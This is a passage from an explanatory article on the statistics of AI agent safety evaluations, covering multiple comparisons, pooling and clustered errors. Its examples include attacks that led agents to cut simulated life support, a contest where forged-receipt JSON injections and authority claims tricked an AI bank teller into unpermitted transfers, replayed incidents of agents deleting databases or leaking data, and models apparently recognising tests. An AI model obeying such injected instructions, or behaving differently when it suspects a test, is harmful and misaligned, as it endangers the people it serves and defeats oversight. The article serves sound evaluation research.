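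Habdank also selected the scripts during development. The development notes list about twenty scenarios over nine versions, tested mainly on Grok, and the study used those that most often produced shutdowns. The reported rates are therefore for attacks chosen for their effectiveness, largely against one model family. A determined attacker would choose attacks the same way, so the rates are relevant to the harm such an attacker could do, but they provide little evidence of how an agent responds to a typical attack.

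Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and both measurements are valid. They discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival's. The rival method had one try per request, while the paper's own had 392. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The gap would still have been statistically significant, because significance tests address only random error.

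### How pooling can reverse a result

The worse model can even look better if the two models face different mixes of attacks. Suppose models A and B each face 25 attacks of two types, with these results.

| Attack type | Attacks that succeed on model A | Attacks that succeed on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Weak | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Total | 18 of 25 (72%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |

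Model B does worse against strong attacks and worse against weak ones, yet looks far safer in total. The reason is that four fifths of A's trials used strong attacks and four fifths of B's used weak ones. Each total is a weighted average of the two rates:

$$A: 0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 0\% = 72\%, \qquad B: 0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 28\%.$$

The large gap in B's favour in the totals came from the mixture of attack types. Fisher's test on those totals gives a p-value of 0.004, which would lead a reader to conclude with some confidence that B is safer. Ten times as many trials in the same proportions would make that conclusion look even firmer. A stratified test avoids this problem by comparing the models only within each attack type and then combining the evidence. Here it gives a p-value of 0.58, so the small gaps against B within attack types may be chance.

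Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests how well language models reason about statistics, includes made-up data in which a drug seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group. Pooling can also hide a difference without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but analyzing ambiguous contexts separately revealed significant declines in fairness about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

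Another remedy is to apply the same weights to both models. With equal weight on strong and weak attacks, the success rates are 45% for A and 55% for B. Because B's rate is higher for each type, no shared set of weights can put B's overall rate below A's. In other cases the order does depend on the weights. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) proposes calculating how far the mix of tasks would have to shift before a lead disappears. Neither remedy works if one model never faced one of the attack types, as with the Grok and GPT families in Habdank's main comparisons.

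Pooling can also make an effect seen in one model on one channel look general. Across the 23 conditions in which Habdank ran both requests, agents complied with the lethal one in 38 of 179 trials and with the harmless one in 30 of 178, counting compliance that lasted to the end of at least one shift. Excluding GPT-5.6 on the trusted channel removes the difference, leaving 25 of 162 trials for the lethal request and 25 of 161 for the harmless one.

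### Correcting for a hundred comparisons

The 23 conditions at four levels of compliance, plus some pooled tests, make roughly 100 comparisons between the lethal and the harmless request. If there were no real differences, and 100 independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five would come out significant, and the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. The chance is lower for the habitat, partly because in 12 of the 23 conditions both requests always failed or both always succeeded, so there was no difference to detect.

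A multiple-comparison correction sets a stricter threshold to allow for this. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons, $K$. Since the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances,

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) \le K \times \frac{0.05}{K} = 0.05.$$

This holds even when the comparisons overlap, as the four levels of compliance do. For 100 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0005.

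The difference between 13 of 17 and 5 of 17 (p = 0.015) fails the full correction by a wide margin. It would fail even a correction for the four levels alone, which sets the threshold at 0.0125. The difference between 16 of 17 and 5 of 17 (p = 0.0002) passes, and Habdank notes that no other comparison between the two requests does.

But that comparison is not fully matched. The lethal count of 16 includes three trials in which the agent gave the shutdown command and reversed it within the same shift. The control count has no equivalent, because an agent that decided to skip the harmless check and reversed that decision within a shift would leave no trace in the data. If only two of the three reversed commands counted, the result would be 15 against 5 (p = 0.0013), and the only comparison that survives the correction would fail it.

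Bonferroni is strict about any false alarm at all, which makes sense when a single false claim would be costly. A researcher who wants a list of leads to follow up may accept a few false ones. The usual method for this is one that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(K)}$, and finds the largest $i$ for which

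$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{K}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false alarms that the researcher will accept. It then declares the $i$ smallest p-values significant. With 100 comparisons and $q$ at 5%, a p-value of 0.015 passes only if at least 30 of the comparisons have p-values of about 0.015 or less. In the habitat study only a handful do, so the result of 13 against 5 fails here as well.

With equal groups, a study needs at least eight trials per group before even a perfect split can survive a correction for 100 comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0005. Grok 4.7 shut down life support in all six trials on the trusted channel and in none of six on the peer channel. This is the most extreme result possible with six trials per group, and its p-value is 0.002. The effect of the channel does survive the correction in a larger comparison. On the three scripts that both families faced,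 Grok 4.6 gave the shutdown command in all six trials on the trusted channel and in none of 15 on the untrusted one (p = 0.00002).

Researchers also have to say which set of comparisons they are correcting for. Huang took the ten highest-scoring entries on a leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark from earlier, which form 45 pairs. When each pair had its own 95% interval and a lead had to be at least two points to count, the ranking of five pairs held up. When the intervals had to be right for all 45 pairs at once, no pair's ranking held up. Separate intervals are appropriate for someone who chose one pair beforehand, but a claim about which entry leads the whole table needs joint intervals.

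Corrections are rare even in medicine. According to *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, fewer than 1% of the late-stage cancer trials it examined controlled the false-alarm rate across their subgroup analyses. A correction also covers only the comparisons that someone counted. Habdank's figure of roughly 100 leaves out the uncountable comparisons that other data would have suggested.

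### From one model generation to the next

The gap between two generations of GPT models is too large to be explained by choosing the comparison after seeing the data. With the same prompt, script and trusted channel, GPT-5.6 gave the shutdown command in 16 of 17 trials (Wilson interval 73% to 99%) and GPT-6 in 1 of 33 (1% to 15%). The p-value is about $6 \times 10^{-11}$, which would remain significant after correcting for hundreds of millions of comparisons.

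The gap also appears when the data are divided in other ways. Each of the three GPT-5.6 variants gave the command in at least five of its five or six trials, while Luna was the only GPT-6 variant to give it, in one of 12 trials. Under the original limit on tool calls per shift, the Luna and Sol variants of GPT-5.6 gave the command in 10 of 11 trials, and those of GPT-6 in one of 11, so the higher limit Habdank set for the newer models is unlikely to explain the improvement.

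The trials cannot show that GPT-6 is harder to attack in general, because Habdank tested it with the script that had worked on GPT-5.6 and did not adapt the script to the newer model. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, so that 20% of all possible scripts work on each, and that whether a script works on one is unrelated to whether it works on the other. If a researcher searches until a script works on the older model and then tries it on both, the success rate will be 100% for the older model and, on average, 20% for the newer one. This 80-point gap comes entirely from the order of the search, and starting with the newer model would reverse it.

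Habdank offers three explanations that the data cannot separate. GPT-6 may really be more robust, it may be vulnerable to different scripts, or it may be better at recognising a test and behaving accordingly. To check the last explanation, Habdank searched the agents' recorded reasoning for words such as "simulation". GPT-5.6 returned no reasoning to search, but the Grok models could be compared. Grok 4.7 used such words before the attack in 54 of 72 trials, and Grok 4.6 did so in six of 84 with the same prompt. That difference is also far beyond chance, although Grok 4.7 was running at its highest reasoning setting. Using such words more often did not make Grok 4.7 safe, as it still cut life support in all six trials on the trusted channel.

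Searching for scripts that work on GPT-6, with the same effort that went into finding those for GPT-5.6, would help to separate the first two explanations. A quicker test would be to run GPT-6 on the three scripts from the earlier phase, which Habdank has not done. On those scripts, GPT-5.6 Luna kept life support off to the end in 15 of 16 trusted-channel trials.

### From a pattern to a finding

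Researchers can reasonably defend grouping their data after seeing it, because this is how people discover things. Gelman and Loken say that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance, and they don't want demands for statistical purity to stop anyone from exploring. A rule against unplanned comparisons would have kept Habdank from noticing that GPT-5.6 complied more readily with the lethal request. Habdank rightly presents this as a hypothesis to test.

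Some patterns found in this way turn out to be real. *Epidermal growth factor receptor (EGFR) mutation and personalized therapy* describes subgroup analyses of a trial called ISEL, which suggested that the lung cancer drug gefitinib extended survival in Asian patients, especially those who had never smoked and those with a tumour type called adenocarcinoma. Researchers then started a new trial, IPASS, with 1,217 East Asian patients who had adenocarcinoma and had smoked little or not at all. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients* reports that, among patients whose tumours had a mutation in the EGFR gene, tumours shrank in 71% of those on gefitinib and 47% of those on chemotherapy. Among patients without the mutation, the figures were 1% and 24%. The original subgroups had hinted at a real difference, but it took new data to show that the response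 to gefitinib depended on the mutation.

Other patterns disappear when tested again, including some that looked stronger. Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues (2026), in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, describe a trial of the drug amlodipine for heart failure. The trial found no overall benefit, but among patients without coronary artery disease, deaths were 46% lower with the drug (p < 0.001). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, the difference between the two groups of patients was significant (p = 0.004), and a biological explanation was available. A second trial with the same protocol, dose and investigators found no benefit in such patients, and the estimated death rate was 9% higher with the drug. Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup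 claims*, found that researchers rarely try to confirm significant subgroup differences, and that when they do try, the differences are not reproduced.

Fresh trials work as a test because the researcher can no longer adapt the comparison to the data. For the habitat, this would mean fixing the model variants, the prompt, the channel, the level of compliance and the statistical test before running new trials. A single planned comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and a pattern that came from luck has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Some journals and registries let researchers publicly record such a plan in advance, which is called preregistration. Habdank had registered an abstract but points out that it did not specify the statistics.

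The new experiment should be larger than the first results suggest, because a gap that stood out among 100 is probably exaggerated. If the true compliance rates were the observed 76% and 29%, the normal approximation gives about 14 trials per request for 80% power. If they were 65% and 40%, it gives about 59. Fisher's test needs somewhat more in both cases. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and significant link between political attitudes and visual judgement, then repeated the experiment before publishing. The repeat had over 99% power to detect an effect as large as the first one, but it found no significant link (p = 0.59).

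The new test has to exclude the original trials, because they suggested the hypothesis. Suppose that 17 new trials per request show no difference, with nine cases of compliance for each. Adding the original 13 and 5 gives 22 of 34 against 14 of 34, a gap of 24 percentage points that comes entirely from the original trials.

New trials with the same two messages could confirm that GPT-5.6 follows one more readily than the other, but they could not show that the danger to human life is the reason. Habdank had refined the lethal scripts for longer than the harmless one, and an agent can check the harmless message's claim, but not the lethal one's, against its own instructions. Every repeat would include these differences. Habdank is therefore developing a benchmark of paired requests that differ only in their consequences, and estimates that it will need samples ten to a hundred times larger.

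## Payment-agent attacks: 140 successes that came from 24 sources

All the attacks on the habitat's agents came from one researcher. Attacks collected from many people should be more varied, but a few of those people may still supply most of the results. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives a large example. Uchibeke's company, APort, ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to talk an AI bank teller into sending money where its rules did not allow. He then replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models from eight companies. The attacks came from 1,128 sessions, each of which was one visitor's series of attempts.

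The contest had five levels with different payment rules. The agent could pay anyone at Level 1, only one or three approved recipients at Levels 2 to 4, and no one at Level 5. Uchibeke replayed each attack at its original level in two forms: the attacker's last message alone, and all the messages in order. He ran both forms with and without a software check made by APort, which compares each payment with the rules before it goes through. Each attack had up to 56 trials. A total of 225,964 trials finished, one for each combination of attack and test conditions.

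### What counted as success

A program read the agent's tool calls and recorded five things separately: a request to pay, a completed payment, the check's decision, whether the recipient was on the approved list, and an unpermitted transfer. At Levels 2 to 4, an unpermitted transfer means money reached a recipient the rules forbid, and only this counts as a successful attack.

The distinction matters most at Level 4. Without the check, models requested a payment in 79.4% of trials at that level, but only 25 of 34,972 trials ended in an unpermitted transfer. The Level 4 prompt allows documented payments to one approved address, and nearly all the requests named that address. Counting every request as a successful attack would have given a success rate of 79.4%.

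Across Levels 2 to 4, Uchibeke found 140 unpermitted transfers in 76,842 trials without the check and none in 69,297 trials with it, although 25,370 of the trials with the check included a permitted payment. As with the drone server's geofence, the zero comes from deterministic code. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but he has released the trial data and analysis script so that others can recompute the results.

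The 140 transfers came from only 24 of the 790 sessions at these levels. One session produced 67 of them, and the top ten, including that one, produced 126, or 90%. The other 14 sessions produced one each. Replaying attacks also raised the count, because some worked on several models. At most 83 different attacks accounted for the 140 transfers.

The results at Level 5 were less concentrated. Without the check, 5,362 trials ended in a payment. Those trials came from 130 of 210 sessions, and 14 sessions accounted for half of them. These payments are weak evidence about the attacks because the Level 5 prompt instructs the model to call the payment tool and states that a guard will intercept the call.

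### How a large count can hold little information

Trials from the same attacker tend to come out alike, because attackers keep failing until they find a weakness and then reuse it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats an expert's hundred attempts, each shaped by the reply to the one before, as a single trial. Likewise, the unit of replication in the simulated towns was the town, not the agent. When the trials in a cluster are only partly alike, the design effect measures how much information is lost.

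Suppose each cluster has $m$ trials, each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two outcomes from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. There are $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of trials in a cluster, so the cluster's total has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. With independent trials it would be $m\sigma^2$. The ratio of the two is the design effect, and dividing the number of trials $n$ by it gives the effective sample size:

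$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}.$$

Suppose 20 attackers each make 50 attempts, 10% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, and the correlation between attempts by the same attacker is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 attempts give as much information as about 93 independent ones. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of 10.8, from 10% ± 1.9 points to 10% ± 6.1 points.

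Asking the same 20 people for 100 attempts each would raise the effective sample size only from 93 to 96, and no number of attempts could raise it above 20/0.2 = 100. Recruiting 20 more people instead would double it from 93 to 185.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that even a tiny correlation matters in a large cluster. With 1,000 trials per cluster, a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of about 11. Correlations in tests of language models can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9 and an effective sample size of 407.

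### Intervals that allow for sessions

Uchibeke computed his intervals by resampling whole sessions. A program draws sessions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, so some can appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the rate. It does this 1,500 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because all the trials in a session are included or left out together, the interval reflects how much they resemble one another.

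Without the check, models requested a payment in 37.1% of trials at Levels 2 to 4. Treating the trials as independent would give an interval of 36.8% to 37.5%. Resampling sessions gives 25.7% to 48.8%, about 34 times as wide. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 1,140, so the 76,842 trials give about as much information on this rate as 67 independent ones would.

That is far below the number of sessions because the sessions are very unequal in size. If all 790 were the same size, each would have about 97 trials, and even a perfect correlation would leave an effective sample size of 790. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the average cluster size for $m$ when sizes differ, which works well if they differ only moderately. In general, $m$ should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by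 the sum of the sizes, which gives large clusters more weight. A session with 40 attacks produces up to 1,120 trials without the check, and a few sessions like that can dominate the result.

Clustered standard errors avoid the need to choose a single $m$ or $\rho$. Miller recommends them whenever questions come in related groups. If $s_{i,c}$ is the outcome of trial $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average over all $n$ trials, his formula is equivalent to

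$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up how far each trial in a cluster lies above or below the average. These deviations partly cancel if the trials are unrelated, but if they all have the same sign, their sum is large, and squaring it makes that cluster add a lot to the standard error. Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage.

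The session totals are enough to roughly calculate the standard error for the 140 unpermitted transfers. Successes are so rare that a session's inner sum is close to its number of successes. The largest session therefore adds about 67², or 4,489, to the sum of squares, compared with about 1 for a session with a single success. The standard error of the count is roughly 70 to 85 transfers, compared with 12 if the trials were independent. The interval around the 0.18% success rate widens from 0.15–0.21% to a range from almost zero to about 0.4%. The 140 transfers are about as informative as three or four independent successes.

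Resampling the sessions also shows how heavily the total depends on one of them. The session with 67 transfers is missing from 37% of resamples, which average 73 transfers. It appears at least twice in another 26%, where the total is usually above 200.

These intervals are still only approximate. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that clustered methods can produce misleading intervals in finite samples, and this sample is difficult for those methods because one session supplied nearly half the successes. Resampling reuses only the attackers who took part, so it cannot account for a more skilled attacker who did not. Putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula is also unsafe, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own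 success rate.

Counting sessions is simpler. Without the check, 24 of 790 sessions (3.0%, Wilson interval 2.1% to 4.5%) produced at least one unpermitted transfer on at least one model. This rate measures how often an attacker succeeds at all, which may be more useful than the share of replayed trials that succeed.

Uchibeke does the same with the zero. Treating the 69,297 trials with the check as independent gives an upper limit of 0.0043%, while applying the rule of three to 790 sessions gives 0.38%. Even that may be too low if some people had several sessions. In *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, his account of the live contest, Uchibeke reports 1,151 sessions but only 459 internet addresses. If the 790 sessions had the same ratio, they came from about 315 addresses, and the limit would be about 0.95%. (People can share an address or use several, so this is only a guide.)

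### Attack type or attacker?

Uchibeke also sorted the attacks by type. The table gives the unpermitted transfers for each type at Levels 2 to 4 without the check.

| Attack type | Last message only | All messages in order |
|---|---|---|
| JSON injection | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| Claim of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct request for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
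| All other types | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

When all the messages were replayed, JSON injection succeeded about 70 times as often as claims of authority. Uchibeke traces the JSON result to 103 attacks that shared one technique, a forged receipt, and came from only eight sessions. The session with 67 transfers must be one of the eight, since only 28 of the 140 transfers came from other attacks. A test that treated the trials as independent would still find the difference between JSON injection and claims of authority highly statistically significant.

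Perhaps the technique is dangerous whoever uses it. Or perhaps one or two skilled people happened to choose it and would have succeeded with something else. Suppose that type and attacker both affect the chance of success, on a scale such as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure):

$$\text{log-odds of success} = \mu + \alpha_{\text{type}} + \beta_{\text{attacker}}.$$

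If one person supplies all the attacks of a type and uses no other type, the data depend only on the sum $\alpha + \beta$. A dangerous type used by an average attacker then fits the data exactly as well as an average type used by an expert, and replaying the same attacks any number of times would not separate the two explanations.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose there are ten equally effective attack types, each used by one person. Nine people succeed 1% of the time, and the tenth, an expert, succeeds 50% of the time. The table will show one type as 50 times more dangerous than the rest.

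All 103 forged-receipt attacks were at policy Level 2, so that level's prompt and rules may also have contributed to their success.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found a similar concentration in a larger contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. They identified five attack templates that worked across several tasks and models, and for four of them, every attack came from a single person. They also ranked 27 strategies by success rate but warned that people who repeat one strategy many times can bias the ranking.

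Even so, their intervals for different kinds of agent are very narrow, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools. The 50 most active people averaged about 4,800 attempts each. With that many attempts per person, a correlation of 0.01 between attempts by the same person would make an interval for the overall success rate about seven times as wide as one that treats attempts as independent.

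To separate the effect of attack type from the effect of the attacker's skill, a study needs several independent attackers for each type. The researchers should assign the types at random, because experts might otherwise all choose the same one. A better design has every attacker try every type. An expert then raises the success rate of every type, and the researchers can compare types within each person. If six attackers all do better with type A than with type B, that is stronger evidence about the types than thousands of attacks from one person. A sign test, which calculates how often chance would make all six agree, gives a p-value of 0.03.

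Researchers should also define the attack types before scoring, because grouping attacks afterward can turn a run of successes into a category. APort did not record techniques systematically during the contest. Uchibeke later assigned the types with a program that checks text patterns in a fixed order and uses the first match. He says the "social engineering" label covers whatever the other patterns missed, even though claims of authority and emotional appeals are social engineering too.

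### The same attacks against every model

Comparing models is easier when they all face the same attacks. In the Gray Swan contest they didn't, because people could choose which anonymised model to attack. Attackers had their highest success rate, 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a set of 2,679 successful attacks, the rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. The replayed set is also biased, because it includes 344 attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5.

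As with benchmark tasks, pairing two models' results on each attack cancels out the difficulty they share:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

If an attack that works on one model tends to work on the other, the covariance is positive and the estimated difference between the models is more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for a test of 164 programming problems on which models score about 50%. A difference must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, and about 8 with it. Pairing and averaging many answers per problem together lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Uchibeke's design is paired but has only one trial per cell.

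In his data, Gemini 3.8 Flash requested a payment in response to 84.3% of the 1,293 Level 4 attacks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 71.2%. These requests are mostly permitted, so the gap does not measure safety. All 14 models requested a payment in response to 809 of the attacks, so those attacks cannot distinguish between models. The standard error of the gap between these two models, based on the published counts, must be between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points when both face the same attacks, before allowing for sessions. It would be 1.6 points if each model faced different attacks.

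The gain is far larger when the two sides of a pair are nearly identical. Uchibeke compared request rates with and without the check on 68,970 pairs that shared the same attack, model and form of replay. The difference was 0.084 percentage points, with a session-clustered interval of −0.020 to +0.189. That interval is about 110 times narrower than the one for the request rate itself. Treating the pairs as independent gives almost the same interval, −0.015 to +0.183, because whatever makes one session's attacks draw more requests does so both with and without the check, and so cancels out in the difference.

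*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of agents that write to their own memory, reports the same pattern. The design effect was 3.75 for the scores, but clustering changed the standard errors of paired differences by at most 15%. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered every prompt, so using the design effect of 5.9 to widen the intervals for comparisons between models would have corrected them in the wrong direction.

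The cancellation fails when a cluster affects two models differently. The forged-receipt attacks led to unpermitted transfers on seven of the 14 models and on none of the others. A comparison between a model from each group would depend largely on the same eight sessions, where the results all differ in the same direction. Paired differences therefore still need clustered standard errors, which Miller's formula can also calculate by using the difference on each attack in place of the outcome.

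The replay also shares a weakness with Habdank's test of GPT-6, because both reused attacks that people had developed against one family of models. APort's *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker* reports that the agents in the live contest ran on Claude, so the attackers wrote each message in response to Claude's replies. No attack at Levels 2 to 4 led to an unpermitted transfer on more than five of the 14 models, but an attacker facing one of the other models could have changed approach.

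## Replayed security incidents: when three runs per condition are enough

In APort's contest, a few sessions supplied most of the successful attacks. Researchers can avoid this by testing many unrelated cases a few times each. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 public reports of incidents in which AI agents caused harm or helped an attacker, such as by deleting files, leaking data or misdirecting payments. AI agents then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline with made-up data, producing 108 replications.

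Each replication has an incident condition with the hazard blamed in the incident report, and nearly all have at least one control condition without it. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In its replication, software tests run on the live database in the incident condition and on a temporary one in the control. After each trial, a program checks the files, records, payments and sent messages for harm. Each of five models ran three trials per condition.

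| Model | Harm in the incident condition | Harm in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% (64 of 357) | 0.2% (1 of 549) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues give overall counts only for Luna. The other models ran the same conditions three times, so their denominators should be similar. Sol's are larger because some of its trials ran twice.

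Luna's 357 trials cover about 119 versions of the incidents, with three trials of each. Treating all the trials as independent gives a Wilson interval of 14% to 22% for its harm rate. If the three trials of each version always had the same outcome, the interval would be about 12% to 26%. Consistent outcomes make it easier to classify each incident, but they also make repeats less informative about other incidents.

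### What three trials can classify

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result when a cell has a low, middling or high underlying rate of harm.

| Underlying rate | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.7% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 85.7% |

Suppose a researcher calls a cell harmful if at least two of its three trials cause harm. The researcher will then mislabel cells with underlying rates of 5% or 95% only 0.7% of the time. At an underlying rate of 50%, neither label is right, but all three trials will still agree in a quarter of cells.

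Wang and colleagues use a more sensitive rule, which counts a model as reproducing the incident if at least one of its three trials is harmful. This rule misses a cell with a true harm rate of 95% once in 8,000 times and a cell with a rate of 50% one time in eight, but it also flags 14% of cells with a rate of only 5%. That is acceptable if the claim is only that the model can reproduce the incident, because one harmful trial is enough to show that.

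They judge each replication on more than three trials by pooling the five models, which gives 15 incident trials and usually 15 or 30 control trials. They compare the two conditions with a one-sided Fisher's test and then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A replication is "supported" if it passes, "suggestive" if at least one incident trial caused harm but the replication doesn't pass, and "not reproduced" if no incident trial caused harm. They found 32 supported, 23 suggestive and 51 not reproduced, plus two that caused harm but had no finished control trials.

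If the correction covers the 106 replications with a control, the p-value threshold with 32 passes is about 0.015. When there is no harm in 30 control trials, four harmful incident trials out of 15 meet that threshold (p = 0.009), but three do not (p = 0.03). So if one model causes harm in all three of its trials and the other four models never do, the replication is only suggestive. With only 15 control trials, again with no harm, six of the 15 incident trials must be harmful.

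### Thirty more trials of fifteen incidents

To check whether the outcomes would repeat, Wang and colleagues ran 15 of the replications another 30 times each with Luna. They chose these 15 before the new trials began.

| Harm in the first round | Replications | Harm in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 7 | 30 of 30 in four, 28 of 30 in two, 20 of 30 in one |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 27 of 30 and 21 of 30 |
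| 1 of 3 | 1 | 12 of 30 |
| None | 5 | None of 30 in three, none of 60 in two |

Two replications ran 60 times because they had two versions or ran twice per repetition. Every replication had the same outcome as before, whether harmful or harmless. The controls ran again for 12 of the 15 and caused no harm in 600 trials.

Nine of the 15 replications gave the same outcome in every repeat, and three more caused harm at least 90% of the time. The other three had harm rates of 40%, 67% and 70%, and the first round could easily have misjudged them. The one at 67% had caused harm in all three original trials. At a rate of 40%, three trials would show no harm 22% of the time. If the second-round rates are the true ones, the first round had about a 73% chance of detecting harm in all ten harmful replications, so the perfect agreement was partly luck.

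The second round also covered only one model and only the replications that the paper discusses by name, which are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, five harmless replications that stayed harmless would be consistent with up to 45% of Luna's other harmless replications causing harm in a longer run. Consistency in one model also doesn't carry over to others. In the rebuilt database deletion, Luna caused no harm in 66 trials over both rounds, while the five models together wiped the data in about half of the incident trials.

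Rerunning cases that were picked for their harmful outcomes often gives a lower rate of harm, because some of the original outcomes were due to chance. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes 152 test cases in which a computer-use agent had caused harm. In five further trials per case, the agent caused harm in 57.6% of trials, and in 12.5% of cases it never caused harm again. The rate in Luna's ten harmful replications hardly changed, going from 87% (26 of 30 trials) to 85% (256 of 300).

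### Where outcomes fall in the middle

Outcomes also mostly repeat in other safety tests. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents four times on each of 212 risky tasks. The share of cells with at least one harmful trial was 46.0% with one trial and only 55.0% with four. If every cell had the same 46% chance of harm on each trial, four trials would have raised that share to 91%. Feng, Xiong and colleagues caution that even four identical outcomes do not show that a cell is deterministic. Chatbots can be consistent too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small model refuses harmful requests, and a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. It took at least three answers to reach 95%.

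Agents doing ordinary office work are less predictable. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), the best agent solved 34% of 94 tasks in only one or two of its three trials.

The clearest counterexample is *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), which tested nine models on business databases, with 8 to 32 trials per cell. A program compared each database before and after the trial to find unauthorised changes that could not be undone. No cell had such damage in every trial. On one task that required approval before a change, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 trials. At that rate, a set of three trials would show no damage 60% of the time.

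Khurdi fixed the main criteria before testing the models held back for confirmation. However, Khurdi designed the tasks to produce intermediate rates, so the results don't show how common such rates are in real work. They do show that three trials per cell can be far too few. Researchers who don't know whether their tasks produce intermediate rates can run a few cells many times before the main experiment. Wang and colleagues did such runs after theirs.

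### What the controls rule out

An agent can cause harm for reasons unrelated to the reported hazard. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming (systems secretly pursuing goals of their own) for often lacking control conditions. Models make random mistakes, so a few bad outcomes are not evidence of bad intent unless a study shows how many would occur without it.

Harm almost never occurred without the hazard. Of the 106 replications with a control, 55 showed harm in the incident condition and at most six showed harm in the control. Even if all six count as evidence against the hazard causing harm, the split is 49 to 6, and a sign test gives a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The test counts replications instead of trials, so similar outcomes among repeats cannot make the evidence look stronger than it is. The overall pattern is convincing even without a precise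 rate for any individual replication.

However, much of this contrast is built into the experiment. Before testing the models, Wang and colleagues ran a scripted reckless agent in every condition, which was supposed to cause harm in the incident condition but not in any control. In the control for the database example, an agent can run the tests carelessly without touching the live data. The 600 harmless control trials therefore show that the builds and the scoring work as intended, but they are weak evidence of how careful the agents are.

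Some controls also had faults that more runs could not fix. In seven replications, including five that were supported, no control passed the check that only the hazard differed between the two conditions. In two supported replications, a malicious component copied every message the agent sent, so sending any message counted as harm, and the results measure the component more than the model.

### Why an incident may fail to reproduce

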